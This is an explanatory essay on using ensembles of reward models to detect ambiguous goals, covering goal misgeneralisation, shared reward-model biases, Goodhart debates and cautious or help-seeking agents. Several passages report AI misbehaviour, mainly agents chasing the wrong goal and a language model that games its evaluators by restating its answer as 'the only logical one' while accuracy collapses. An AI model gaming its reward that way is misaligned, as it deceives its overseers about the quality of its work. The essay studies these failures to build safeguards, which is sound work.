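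A good policy can even come with a worse reward model. In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's total training from one million to eight million steps without changing the number of comparisons. More training improved the first agent but made the second agent worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled first agent produced comparisons mostly of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained agent.

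### When a reward ensemble is evidence about the policy

What we can learn about an agent's behaviour from an ensemble depends on how the agent uses the reward models. If a language model writes 64 responses and returns the one with the highest average score, the reward models' scores determine the output. When the models disagree about those responses, they therefore disagree about what the system should do next. The same applies to an agent that plans each move by comparing the scores of possible outcomes.

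A policy no longer uses the reward model once training ends, so disagreement between reward models is then informative about the policy mainly if it learned from the same ambiguous data. Suppose that, after training on ordinary CoinRun levels, some reward models reward reaching the coin and others reward reaching the wall. Those levels are consistent with both goals, so a policy trained only on them had no way to tell which was intended. The proof by Friedl and colleagues implies that the policy may have learned the wrong goal, but the disagreement doesn't show that it did.

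Disagreement between the reward models is weaker evidence about whether the policy has learned the right goal if the policy and the reward models were trained on different data. For example, people might have labelled pictures of coins in the middle of a level for the reward models, while the policy played only ordinary levels. The reward models could then all correctly agree that the coin is the goal, and the policy would still run to the wall. The reward models could also disagree when the policy has learned the right goal from experience that they lack.

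Agreement between learned reward functions is poor evidence about the policy's goal, even when they are trained on the same data as the policy. For example, the shield-gathering agent in the experiments by Shah and colleagues pursued a goal that was inconsistent with the rewards it received in training.

One way to close the gap is to run the policy in a simulation of the new situation and score its path with every reward model. The loss between plans, defined earlier, can be used here by replacing the other member's best plan with the policy's own path. Suppose one member rewards the coin and another rewards the right-hand end, like the two hypotheses Armstrong and colleagues obtained with ACE. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall has a loss of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the ambiguity matters for what this agent is about to do. If the loss were close to 0 under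 both, the members' disagreement about other outcomes would matter much less.

The check can also catch a wrong policy when the reward models agree. Suppose ten apples are available and the shield-gathering agent collects only two. If every reward model gives one point per apple and nothing for shields, the loss is 0.8 under all of them. The loss alone doesn't show whether the agent lacks skill or is pursuing a different goal, so a person would have to watch what it does. No published study appears to have tested this check. It requires a simulator that reproduces the new situation, and it would miss the problem if every reward model had learned to reward the wall.

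### Predicting goals from the training history

Another approach is to predict what a policy will pursue from how it was trained. Small changes in training can greatly change what the policy pursues. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere in new levels.

Brown and Young developed a way to make such predictions for their maze agents, trained to reach either one object or two different objects in sequence. Features of the first object often still attracted an agent after it had trained on the second. If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the attraction to red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the objects could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

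Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network with a few numbers that determine which objects it will pursue. It then simulates how training would change those numbers. For a stage with a single target object, it adjusts them by small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent reaches the target before time runs out. The second term is largest when *p* is 50%, so a higher τ represents an agent that learns to reach its target less reliably.

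A simplified example shows why a familiar feature slows the learning of a new one. Suppose each feature has an attraction, and *p* = σ(*z*), where *z* is the sum of the target's attractions and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. If τ is zero, the learning speed for every feature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). With no attraction at the start, *p* is 0.5 and this product is 0.25. If red already has an attraction of 3, *p* is 0.95 and the product is 0.045, so the attraction of the new shape starts to grow at less than a fifth of the speed.

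Brown and Young applied the method to 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a distracting object in the maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The predictions matched the agents' choices well, and the method also worked for types of training sequence not used to fit it.

These predictions are about the policy, which a reward ensemble doesn't measure, and they can be made before the agent enters a new situation. But they require a record of the agent's training and a list of the features that might matter. In the mazes, the list was short because the objects differed only in shape and colour. In CoinRun, someone would have had to think of "the right-hand end of the level" as a possible goal. An ensemble doesn't need such a list, since its members can disagree over a feature that nobody thought of.

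## When every reward model agrees and is wrong

Reward models can disagree over a feature nobody anticipated only if some of them have learned it and others haven't. If they all make the same mistake, the detector doesn't flag it and the agent goes ahead. They can share a mistake because training biased them all in the same way, because they all depend on features that leave out something important, or because a search has found outcomes that they all overrate.

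### A bias that averaging leaves in place

Adding members to an ensemble removes their separate errors and keeps the error they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this for a policy trained on the average score of an ensemble, with the usual penalty for moving away from its original behaviour π_base. The best policy under such a penalty is

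$$\pi_{r,\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose *n* reward models are independent draws from one training procedure, with bounded scores. Let *R_n* be their average, r̄ the average over infinitely many draws and *r*\* the true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n,\lambda)}[r^*]\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r,\lambda)}[r^*]$$

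and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many members. If the members are unbiased, r̄ equals *r*\* and the policy approaches the best one possible. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward, at the same rate.

A small example shows what this does to the detector. Someone asks for a condolence letter in the form of a court filing, and there are two drafts. The draft that follows the legal form deserves a score one point higher than the ordinary letter. In one ensemble, each member estimates this gap as 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. In another, training has also given every member a two-point bias towards ordinary letters, so the estimates average −1. When λ is close to zero, the policy simply returns the draft with the higher average score. If the errors follow a bell curve,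 the results are:

| Members | Right draft chosen, no bias | Right draft chosen, shared bias | Pairs of members that disagree, either ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | – |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 27% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 27% |

A larger biased ensemble picks the wrong draft more reliably. Pairs of models disagree equally often in both ensembles because the average gaps, 1 and −1, are equally far from zero. If the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, fewer than one pair in 1,000 would disagree, and the detector would classify the request as familiar with or without the two-point bias.

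A weaker penalty (a smaller λ) makes a shared bias more harmful. If the biased reward overrates a response by two points, the trained policy's odds of producing it rather than a correctly scored response are e^(2/λ) times those of the ideal policy, or about 7 times for λ = 1 and 55 times for λ = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for the faults that all ensemble members shared in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but they ran no ensemble experiments themselves.

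Current reward models share biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could otherwise judge correctly, the models favored the suggestion on 24% to 63% of those questions. The questions were of familiar kinds. Nobody combined the five models into an ensemble, so it is unknown how often all five would have been wrong together.

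Length bias, by contrast, varied between models. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias. An ensemble of these models could therefore disagree about a long answer and flag it. Disagreement fails to reveal a bias only when nearly all the models share it.

Engineers can remove some shared biases once they know about them. Fein and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average internal features on hedged answers and on direct ones, then removed that direction from the features before scoring. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models. The same method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to favor agreement when the user was correct.

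Using models from many developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on answering multiple-choice questions, rather than on scoring answers as a reward model does. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

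Those numbers are more encouraging for detecting errors than for majority voting. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. Flagging every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have caught about nine-tenths of the majority's errors. It would also have flagged every question that only one weak model got wrong, and the paper's totals don't show how many of those there were.

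### Features that every member inherits

When the members are output heads on one frozen network, the network's features limit what they can disagree about. Let φ(*y*, *g*) be the features for outcome *y* under goal *g*, and let member *k* compute its score from them as *r_k*(*y*, *g*) = *h_k*(φ(*y*, *g*)). If the network gives a new goal *g′* the same features as a familiar goal *g*, then

$$\varphi(y,g')=\varphi(y,g)\ \text{for every } y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_k(y,g')=r_k(y,g)\ \text{for every } k \text{ and } y$$

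If the reward heads read features that don't distinguish the new goal from the old one, they disagree equally about both, however many heads there are and however they were trained. Heads that read the CoinRun agent's features could have this limit, because those features may not have represented the coin.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested a similar design with world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Three predictors shared one frozen image encoder. In a simulated task where a round pusher moved a T-shaped block, they compared the predictors' disagreement with the actual error in the block's predicted position. The experiment used no reward models and tested only unfamiliar situations, not unfamiliar goals.

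Disagreement predicted error fairly well on familiar data. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with the error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. When the models predicted further ahead from their own predictions, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

The researchers then changed the world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change:

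| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, on the step it happened | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | × 1.13 |

Two steps after the shove, which no model could have predicted, the displaced block was visible in the input, yet disagreement was 26% below its normal level. A threshold that flagged 5% of normal runs flagged 2% of the runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting had no effect on how the block moved, but it raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

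The encoder was only part of the problem. A simple classifier could recognise the slippery floor from the encoder's features with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features contained some evidence that the predictors didn't use. Each predictor received three successive images. Replacing the first two with copies of the third removed all signs of motion but changed the error by less than 3%.

During training, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, and friction never varied, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. All three predictors learned to ignore motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, but they didn't build one. They tested three members on one task and trained them for only about 5% as many steps as the original model.

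The lesson applies, with a qualification, to reward heads that share a base model. If the base model's features don't distinguish an unfamiliar goal from a familiar one, the equation above applies and no change to the heads can help. If the features do distinguish them but the preference data never required the distinction, whether the heads disagree depends on how they are built. Heads that start with no weight on the unused features, or lose it during training, will all ignore those features. Heads held close to different random starting weights, as in *RewardUQ*, can still weigh them differently and so disagree. This method may be harder to apply to a deep predictor whose early layers have learned to discard the information that distinguishes the goals.

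Reward models also inherit preferences from the base model they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement. Even when two models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, the Gemma model ranked versions of "Love" highest and the Llama model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

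Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. Ten heads on Gemma could easily agree on "Love" even if no preference data had settled the question. Adding an ensemble member built on Llama would probably expose the ambiguity, which is a good reason to mix base models even if the preference data stay the same.

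The lighting result suggests another weakness, though nobody has tested it with goals. If disagreement depends mostly on how unusual an input looks, the method could flag an oddly worded request for something ordinary and miss a request that uses familiar words in a new sense.

### Searching for outcomes that all members overrate

So far the outcomes have been given in advance, but an agent that searches for the highest average score will tend to find outcomes that the reward models all score too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how this effect depends on the correlation between the models' errors.

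Suppose *J* members have comparable scores, so that member *j* gives an outcome its true quality plus an error *e_j*. The errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Let ē be the error of the average score, and *D* the variance of the members' scores around their average. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

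These two quantities always add up to σ². For members of a given accuracy, any increase in the error that survives averaging lowers the disagreement by the same amount. With four members and σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The ensemble that disagrees least is the most dangerous of these. In the paper's tests on real reward models, a panel of four from three model families reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

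No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares. If every model gives a draft a 3, the draft may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 and every model may have overrated it by two points. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgement or an answer that someone can check.

Search makes the shared error larger. If an agent picks the outcome with the highest average score out of *K* candidates, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance *v* = Var(ē), then

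$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement of the winner}]\;\le\;\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

With 64 candidates, the bound is 1.4 points for the uncorrelated ensemble in the table and 2.8 points for the most correlated one. Searching 4,096 candidates raises the bound by only 41%.

Disagreement between reward models need not grow as the search for a high-scoring outcome gets longer. If the models' errors are bell-shaped, with equal variances and equal correlations, the average of their scores is statistically independent of their spread. Picking the outcome with the highest average then has no effect on the expected disagreement, so a longer search picks a more overrated outcome without a stronger warning. These assumptions don't always hold in practice. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the models' rankings diverged as training went on, even while the models shared some of the worst faults.

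Penalising disagreement made almost no difference in one of the paper's tests. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score solved 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from that average solved 13. The language model that wrote the answers was weak and produced no correct answer for most of the problems.

The paper also tested using disagreement to choose training prompts. One small language model trained for three rounds on the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and another trained on randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge scored the first model higher in all three repetitions, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Three repetitions are too few to show whether choosing prompts this way helps. Under both methods, the preference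 labels came from the average score of the original judges, so any error those judges shared went into the training data.

### Four evaluators and a falling test score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show how extended training can affect a mixed group of evaluators. They trained a language model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the logarithm of an evaluator's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%.

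When training went on much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to state that its conclusion was the only logical one, and the evaluator tended to accept such claims.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training as the reward climbed. The evaluators were language models answering a question, not trained reward models. The task stayed familiar throughout training, and only the responses became strange.

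Rentschler and Roberts didn't measure disagreement. They say that "most" evaluators endorsed the bad answers, so disagreement might have flagged those answers. But the reward averages the evaluators' log-probabilities, so one strong dissent lowers it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Strong dissent is therefore less likely when the reward keeps rising to a high level.

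Outside evidence did help. In tests where the model evaluated itself, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator could see the true answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. For an unfamiliar goal, however, there may be no known answers until a person supplies some.

### Whether a mixture of reward functions is safe to maximise

Researchers have also debated this problem more generally, as a question about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) argued that an agent could largely avoid the problem by treating its instructions as evidence about what people want, and by allowing properly for their biases and overconfidence. The agent would maximise the average of many candidate reward functions, weighted by their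 probability.

Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted average of somewhat wrong functions is just another somewhat wrong function. The average might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but there is no clear reason to think it would never fail. Bayesian guarantees also usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses, but there may be no single function that captures what people want.

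Even if the true reward function is on the list, it is guaranteed to influence the choice of plan only if its weight is above one half. Suppose every candidate scores plans from 0 to 1, the true function has weight *w*, and some plan scores 1 under it. That plan has a weighted average of at least *w*. A plan that scores 0 under the true function averages at most 1 − *w*, so it can't win if *w* is more than one half. More generally, the winning plan must have a true score of at least 2 − 1/*w*, which is 0.33 for *w* = 0.6 and 0.89 for *w* = 0.9.

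For example, suppose an agent has five equally weighted candidate reward functions, one of which is true. A compromise plan scores 0.75 under all five. An extreme plan scores 1 under the four wrong functions and 0 under the true one, so it averages 0.8, and an agent that maximizes the average score chooses it.

A disagreement detector can work with much less weight on the true reward function than an average needs. In this example, the standard deviation across members is 0 for the compromise and 0.4 for the extreme plan, so a sensible threshold would stop the agent even though the true function has only a fifth of the weight. The detector fails when no member gives the plan a low reward, or when too few do to push the standard deviation past the threshold.

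Armstrong answered in a comment that the one-half rule holds only if the true value of a plan rises roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. If losing something essential is extremely bad, a small weight on the true function is enough to prevent that loss. In the example, if the true function gave the extreme plan −10 instead of 0, the plan's average would be −1.2 and the compromise would win. This protection depends on the scale of the scores. Rescaling every member's scores to run from 0 to 1 helps when measuring disagreement, but it would remove the protection if the agent also used the rescaled scores to choose its plan.

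Demski agreed that some such assumption was necessary but doubted that uncertainty alone makes an agent compromise. An agent that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples could make an object that serves as both. But if that object yields only 40% of the maximum under each goal, making only paperclips has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4.

One alternative is to maximise the lowest score that any candidate reward function gives. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that this rule ignores how much is lost for each gain, so an agent could sacrifice an unlimited amount of one good thing for a tiny chance of improving whatever scores worst. A reader replied that planning for the worst is reasonable when an enemy is laying landmines, because the enemy chooses the locations to do the most harm. Strong search is somewhat like that enemy, since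 it tends to find the places where the average score is wrong.

Demski favours limiting the search, for instance by choosing at random among the better-scoring ordinary actions, and allowing more optimisation only as the agent becomes more certain of the goal. *Evaluator Ensembles* partly supports this, because its bound on overstatement falls when there are fewer candidates. A later *AISC team report* accepts that ideal beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allowed, but adds that specifying and updating them is intractable in practice.

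Both sides accept that a mixture can't make up for something every candidate leaves out, such as the legal form of the condolence letter.

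## What to do with a flagged goal

When the members of an ensemble disagree about a goal, the agent can ask a person what the goal means, look for a plan that works under every interpretation, or decline. Only asking resolves the ambiguity, but it takes a person's time and has to happen before the agent acts.

### The check before acting

The following algorithm combines the measures described earlier. It takes a goal *g*, an ensemble of *K* reward models and a threshold τ set on familiar goals.

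1. Propose a varied set of outcomes for *g*, including some that the agent can't bring about itself.
2. Score every outcome under *g* with all *K* members.
3. Compare the gap between each member's highest and lowest scores with its usual gap. If nearly all the gaps are unusually small, propose a wider range of outcomes. If they stay small, ask a person.
4. Compute the disagreement *D*(*g*) over the outcomes that at least one member ranks near the top.
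5. If *D*(*g*) ≤ τ, choose a plan, predict its outcome and score that outcome with every member. Proceed if the members agree that it is a success.
6. Otherwise, ask a person a question that separates the members, update the ensemble with the answer and return to step 2.
7. If nobody can answer in time, take a plan that every member accepts. If there is none, decline.

Step 5 needs a model of the world because the agent has to predict a plan's outcome before carrying it out. Step 1 needs one too if the agent proposes outcomes by imagining the results of its plans. A language model that only writes answers doesn't need one, since the answer is the outcome. If it can also send emails or run code, it needs one to predict what those actions will do.

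The check can fail if the proposed outcomes leave out the one that matters. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces holding only mugs and ingredients, and now faces one with a vase. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Reward models trained on those data might well disagree about a broken vase, but they score only the outcomes they are given. If every proposed outcome describes the mug but not the vase, the models agree and the robot goes ahead.

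More proposals help if the world model can produce the missing outcome. An outcome that makes up 1% of proposals is absent from a set of 100 about 37% of the time, and from a set of 300 about 5% of the time. If the world model cannot represent the vase, adding proposals does not help. The robot could repeat the check whenever its surroundings differ from its predictions, but this would help only if it noticed the vase before knocking it over.

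### Asking a person

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. Each clip showed one or two seconds of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and people picked the better clip in each pair. The method drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

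With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The rule for selecting pairs doesn't seem to have contributed much. In some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving later found no benefit from a similar rule for language reward models.

Those experiments used questions to improve a reward model in general, but a question about a flagged goal has to resolve one particular ambiguity. Suppose the instruction is to put a red circle above a blue square, and four equally weighted members have learned different meanings of "above". The agent can show a person a board and ask whether it satisfies the instruction.

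| Position of the circle | Directly above | Same column, any height | Next row up, any column | Any higher row | Information from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly above the square | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Two squares above it | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 bit |
| One row up, one column across | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 bit |
| Two rows up, one column across | No | No | No | Yes | 0.81 bits |

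Asking about the two boards worth one bit each is enough to pick out one of the four meanings. Asking about a random board usually wouldn't narrow them down, because most boards fail under all four. ACE had only two hypotheses about CoinRun, so it needed a single human choice.

Reward models often give probabilities instead of firm answers. If member *k* gives question *q* a probability *p_k*(*q*) of the answer "yes", the expected information is

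$$I(q)=h\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k(q)\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k h\big(p_k(q)\big),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If all members predict 50%, the question is worth 0 bits, because the answer would not favour any member over another. If half predict 95% and half predict 5%, it is worth 0.71 bits. Human error lowers the value in the same way. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would reduce the value of each one-bit question in the table to 0.71 bits.

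Some questions that separate the members are not worth asking. Placing the circle directly above the square satisfies all four meanings, so an agent that can do this does not need to know which one is right. Ideally, the agent would choose questions by how much the answer should improve its decision, but Christiano and colleagues left this to future work. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) takes a step towards this for language models. Its method starts with a response that scores best under one random draw from its posterior, then picks a second response for the person to compare with the first. One of its two ways of picking the second favours other strong responses, so the person compares answers the model might give.

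The person might also mean something that no member has learned. If "above" meant "at most two squares higher in the same column", the two answers would point to "same column, any height", which is wrong for a circle five squares up. The agent should test the remaining meaning on another board or two, and let people say that a question makes no sense. Christiano and colleagues left such responses out of their training data, but for a flagged goal they would be a useful sign that the ensemble is missing something.

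The agent may need to ask about the goal again later. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so they kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes by asking. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees a situation *x_t* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. Each action *y_t* has some chance μ_t(*x_t*, *y_t*) of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* steps safely and its own:

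$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where π*ᵐ* is the mentor's policy. Multiplying the chances makes small risks matter. A 0.1% risk at each of 10,000 steps leaves only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Their first result, a negative one, is that any agent whose share of steps spent asking falls towards zero will have regret approaching 1 in some worlds, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask about every section, so it has to guess in most of them, and the harm from its wrong guesses multiplies.

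The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if what works in one situation works almost as well in similar ones. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random steps and uses the answers to update the weights. On other steps it follows one of the candidates, but asks if the mentor has never shown it the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which it asks then fall to zero as *T* grows.

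Regret and the share of steps spent asking may fall very slowly, however. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper bounds after *T* steps shrink roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) for regret and *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)) for the share of steps spent asking. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps are 0.01 for regret and 10% for asking when *n* = 1, but 0.52 and 72% when *n* = 10. An agent might do better than these bounds in practice, but they guarantee little for an agent that relies on camera images, because each image takes many numbers to describe.

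Plaut also describes a later proof for environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent can't start again. It guarantees that the average regret per step goes to zero, but not that the total does.

Both proofs are about unfamiliar situations and use distances instead of ensembles. Disagreement between reward models could replace distance in the algorithm, but the guarantee would not carry over, because the models can agree about something they were never trained on. The CoinRun experiments also showed that a real detector can easily trigger a query at the wrong moment.

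### Scoring outcomes cautiously

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can score outcomes in a way that counts disagreement against them. Two common formulas are the worst-case score and the average minus a variance penalty:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(y,g)=\min_k r_k(y,g),\qquad R_{\text{pen}}(y,g)=\bar r(y,g)-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(r_k(y,g)-\bar r(y,g)\big)^2$$

Suppose three members give a cautious draft of a letter scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and a bold draft 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The bold draft has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57. The cautious draft has the higher worst-case score, 0.5 against 0, and also the higher penalised average if λ is above one third.

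The variance penalty can count a high score against a draft, a fault the worst-case score avoids. Suppose one draft scores 0.5 from all three members and another scores 0.5, 0.5 and 2. No member gives the second draft a lower score, but the penalised average rejects it for any λ above 1 because the score of 2 raises the variance.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both formulas on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five small reward models from different random seeds. A much larger reward model provided the labels and served as the measure of true quality. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. The prompts were ordinary instructions, so only the responses could become unfamiliar.

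When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three methods of combining scores beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the plain average eventually lowered true quality, while the two cautious methods avoided this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline in true quality but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the decline without visibly hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably hurt performance.

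With noisy labels, disagreement between the reward functions grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average score, but only by about 20% when training penalized variance in their scores.

A similar penalty did not help the largest models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Small reward models trained on noisy labels probably make more errors that the other models don't share, and a cautious score helps most with those errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) kept the worst-case score but replaced the separate models with linear heads on a shared network.

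### Planning for the worst member

For an agent that acts over many steps, the worst case can apply to a whole route or to each step separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both with the robot that avoided lava, using reward functions sampled from its posterior. For a route ξ through situations *s*, the two plans are

$$\xi_{\text{route}}=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_k\sum_{s\in\xi} r_k(s),\qquad \xi_{\text{step}}=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_k r_k(s)$$

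Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains. One reward function gives −10 to the first and 0 to the second, and another does the reverse. The route's worst-case total is −10, but adding up the worst case at each step gives −20. Adding up the worst cases worked substantially better in their tests. They suspect this is because it needs only one reward function to penalise each dangerous terrain, whereas using the worst-case total needs a single reward function that penalises all of them.

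Either version requires a common zero point for the members' scores. Otherwise, adding a constant to one member's scores can change which member gives the lowest score, even though it doesn't change that member's preferences. If every member scores action B as zero, the agent picks B unless all of them prefer A. Scoring the starting position as zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Scoring the average behaviour from training as zero worked best, probably because the new maps still allowed routes much like the old ones.

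A language model could use refusal as its baseline, answering only if every reward function in the ensemble scores the answer higher than a refusal.

The robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and suggest addressing this by asking the designer more questions.

### Requiring every leading hypothesis to agree

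Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, combine caution and asking in one rule. Their agent imitates a human demonstrator and keeps many models of how that person behaves. At each step it considers the set *M* of leading models and gives each action *a* the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It spends the remaining probability on asking:

$$P(a)=\min_{m\in M}P_m(a),\qquad P(\text{ask})=1-\sum_a \min_{m\in M}P_m(a)$$

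Suppose one leading model predicts that the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another predicts left 20% and right 80%. The agent goes left 20% of the time, goes right 30% and asks the remaining 50%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

A model counts as leading if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all likelier ones. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the leading set, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it. Lowering α makes this guarantee more likely to hold, but the agent asks more questions.

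In a small simulation, the agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The agent started with 531,441 possible models of the human recommender. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the human for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

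These are models of a person's behaviour, not reward functions. Under an equivalent rule for a reward ensemble, the agent would carry out a plan only if every leading member scored it as a success. Experiments with ensembles of policies support a similar approach. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which an agent became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when its imitators disagreed enough.

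Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied a similar idea to planning. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world, including its rewards, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models. For any type of event that has never happened, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Engineers don't have to name the event in advance. The agent also defers to a mentor less and less over time, and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

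Computing the agent's posterior is intractable in general. The theorems also assume that the list of models includes the true one, which a small ensemble can't guarantee.

### The costs of caution

If a plan must pass every member of the ensemble, a larger ensemble will block more harmless plans. If each member independently rejects 5% of harmless plans, an ensemble of five blocks 23% of them and an ensemble of 29 blocks 77%. Yet 29 independent members were needed to make the ensemble unlikely to miss an interpretation with 10% probability. Weighting the members, or ignoring those with little support, would reduce the number of refusals, but the ensemble would again miss some of those interpretations.

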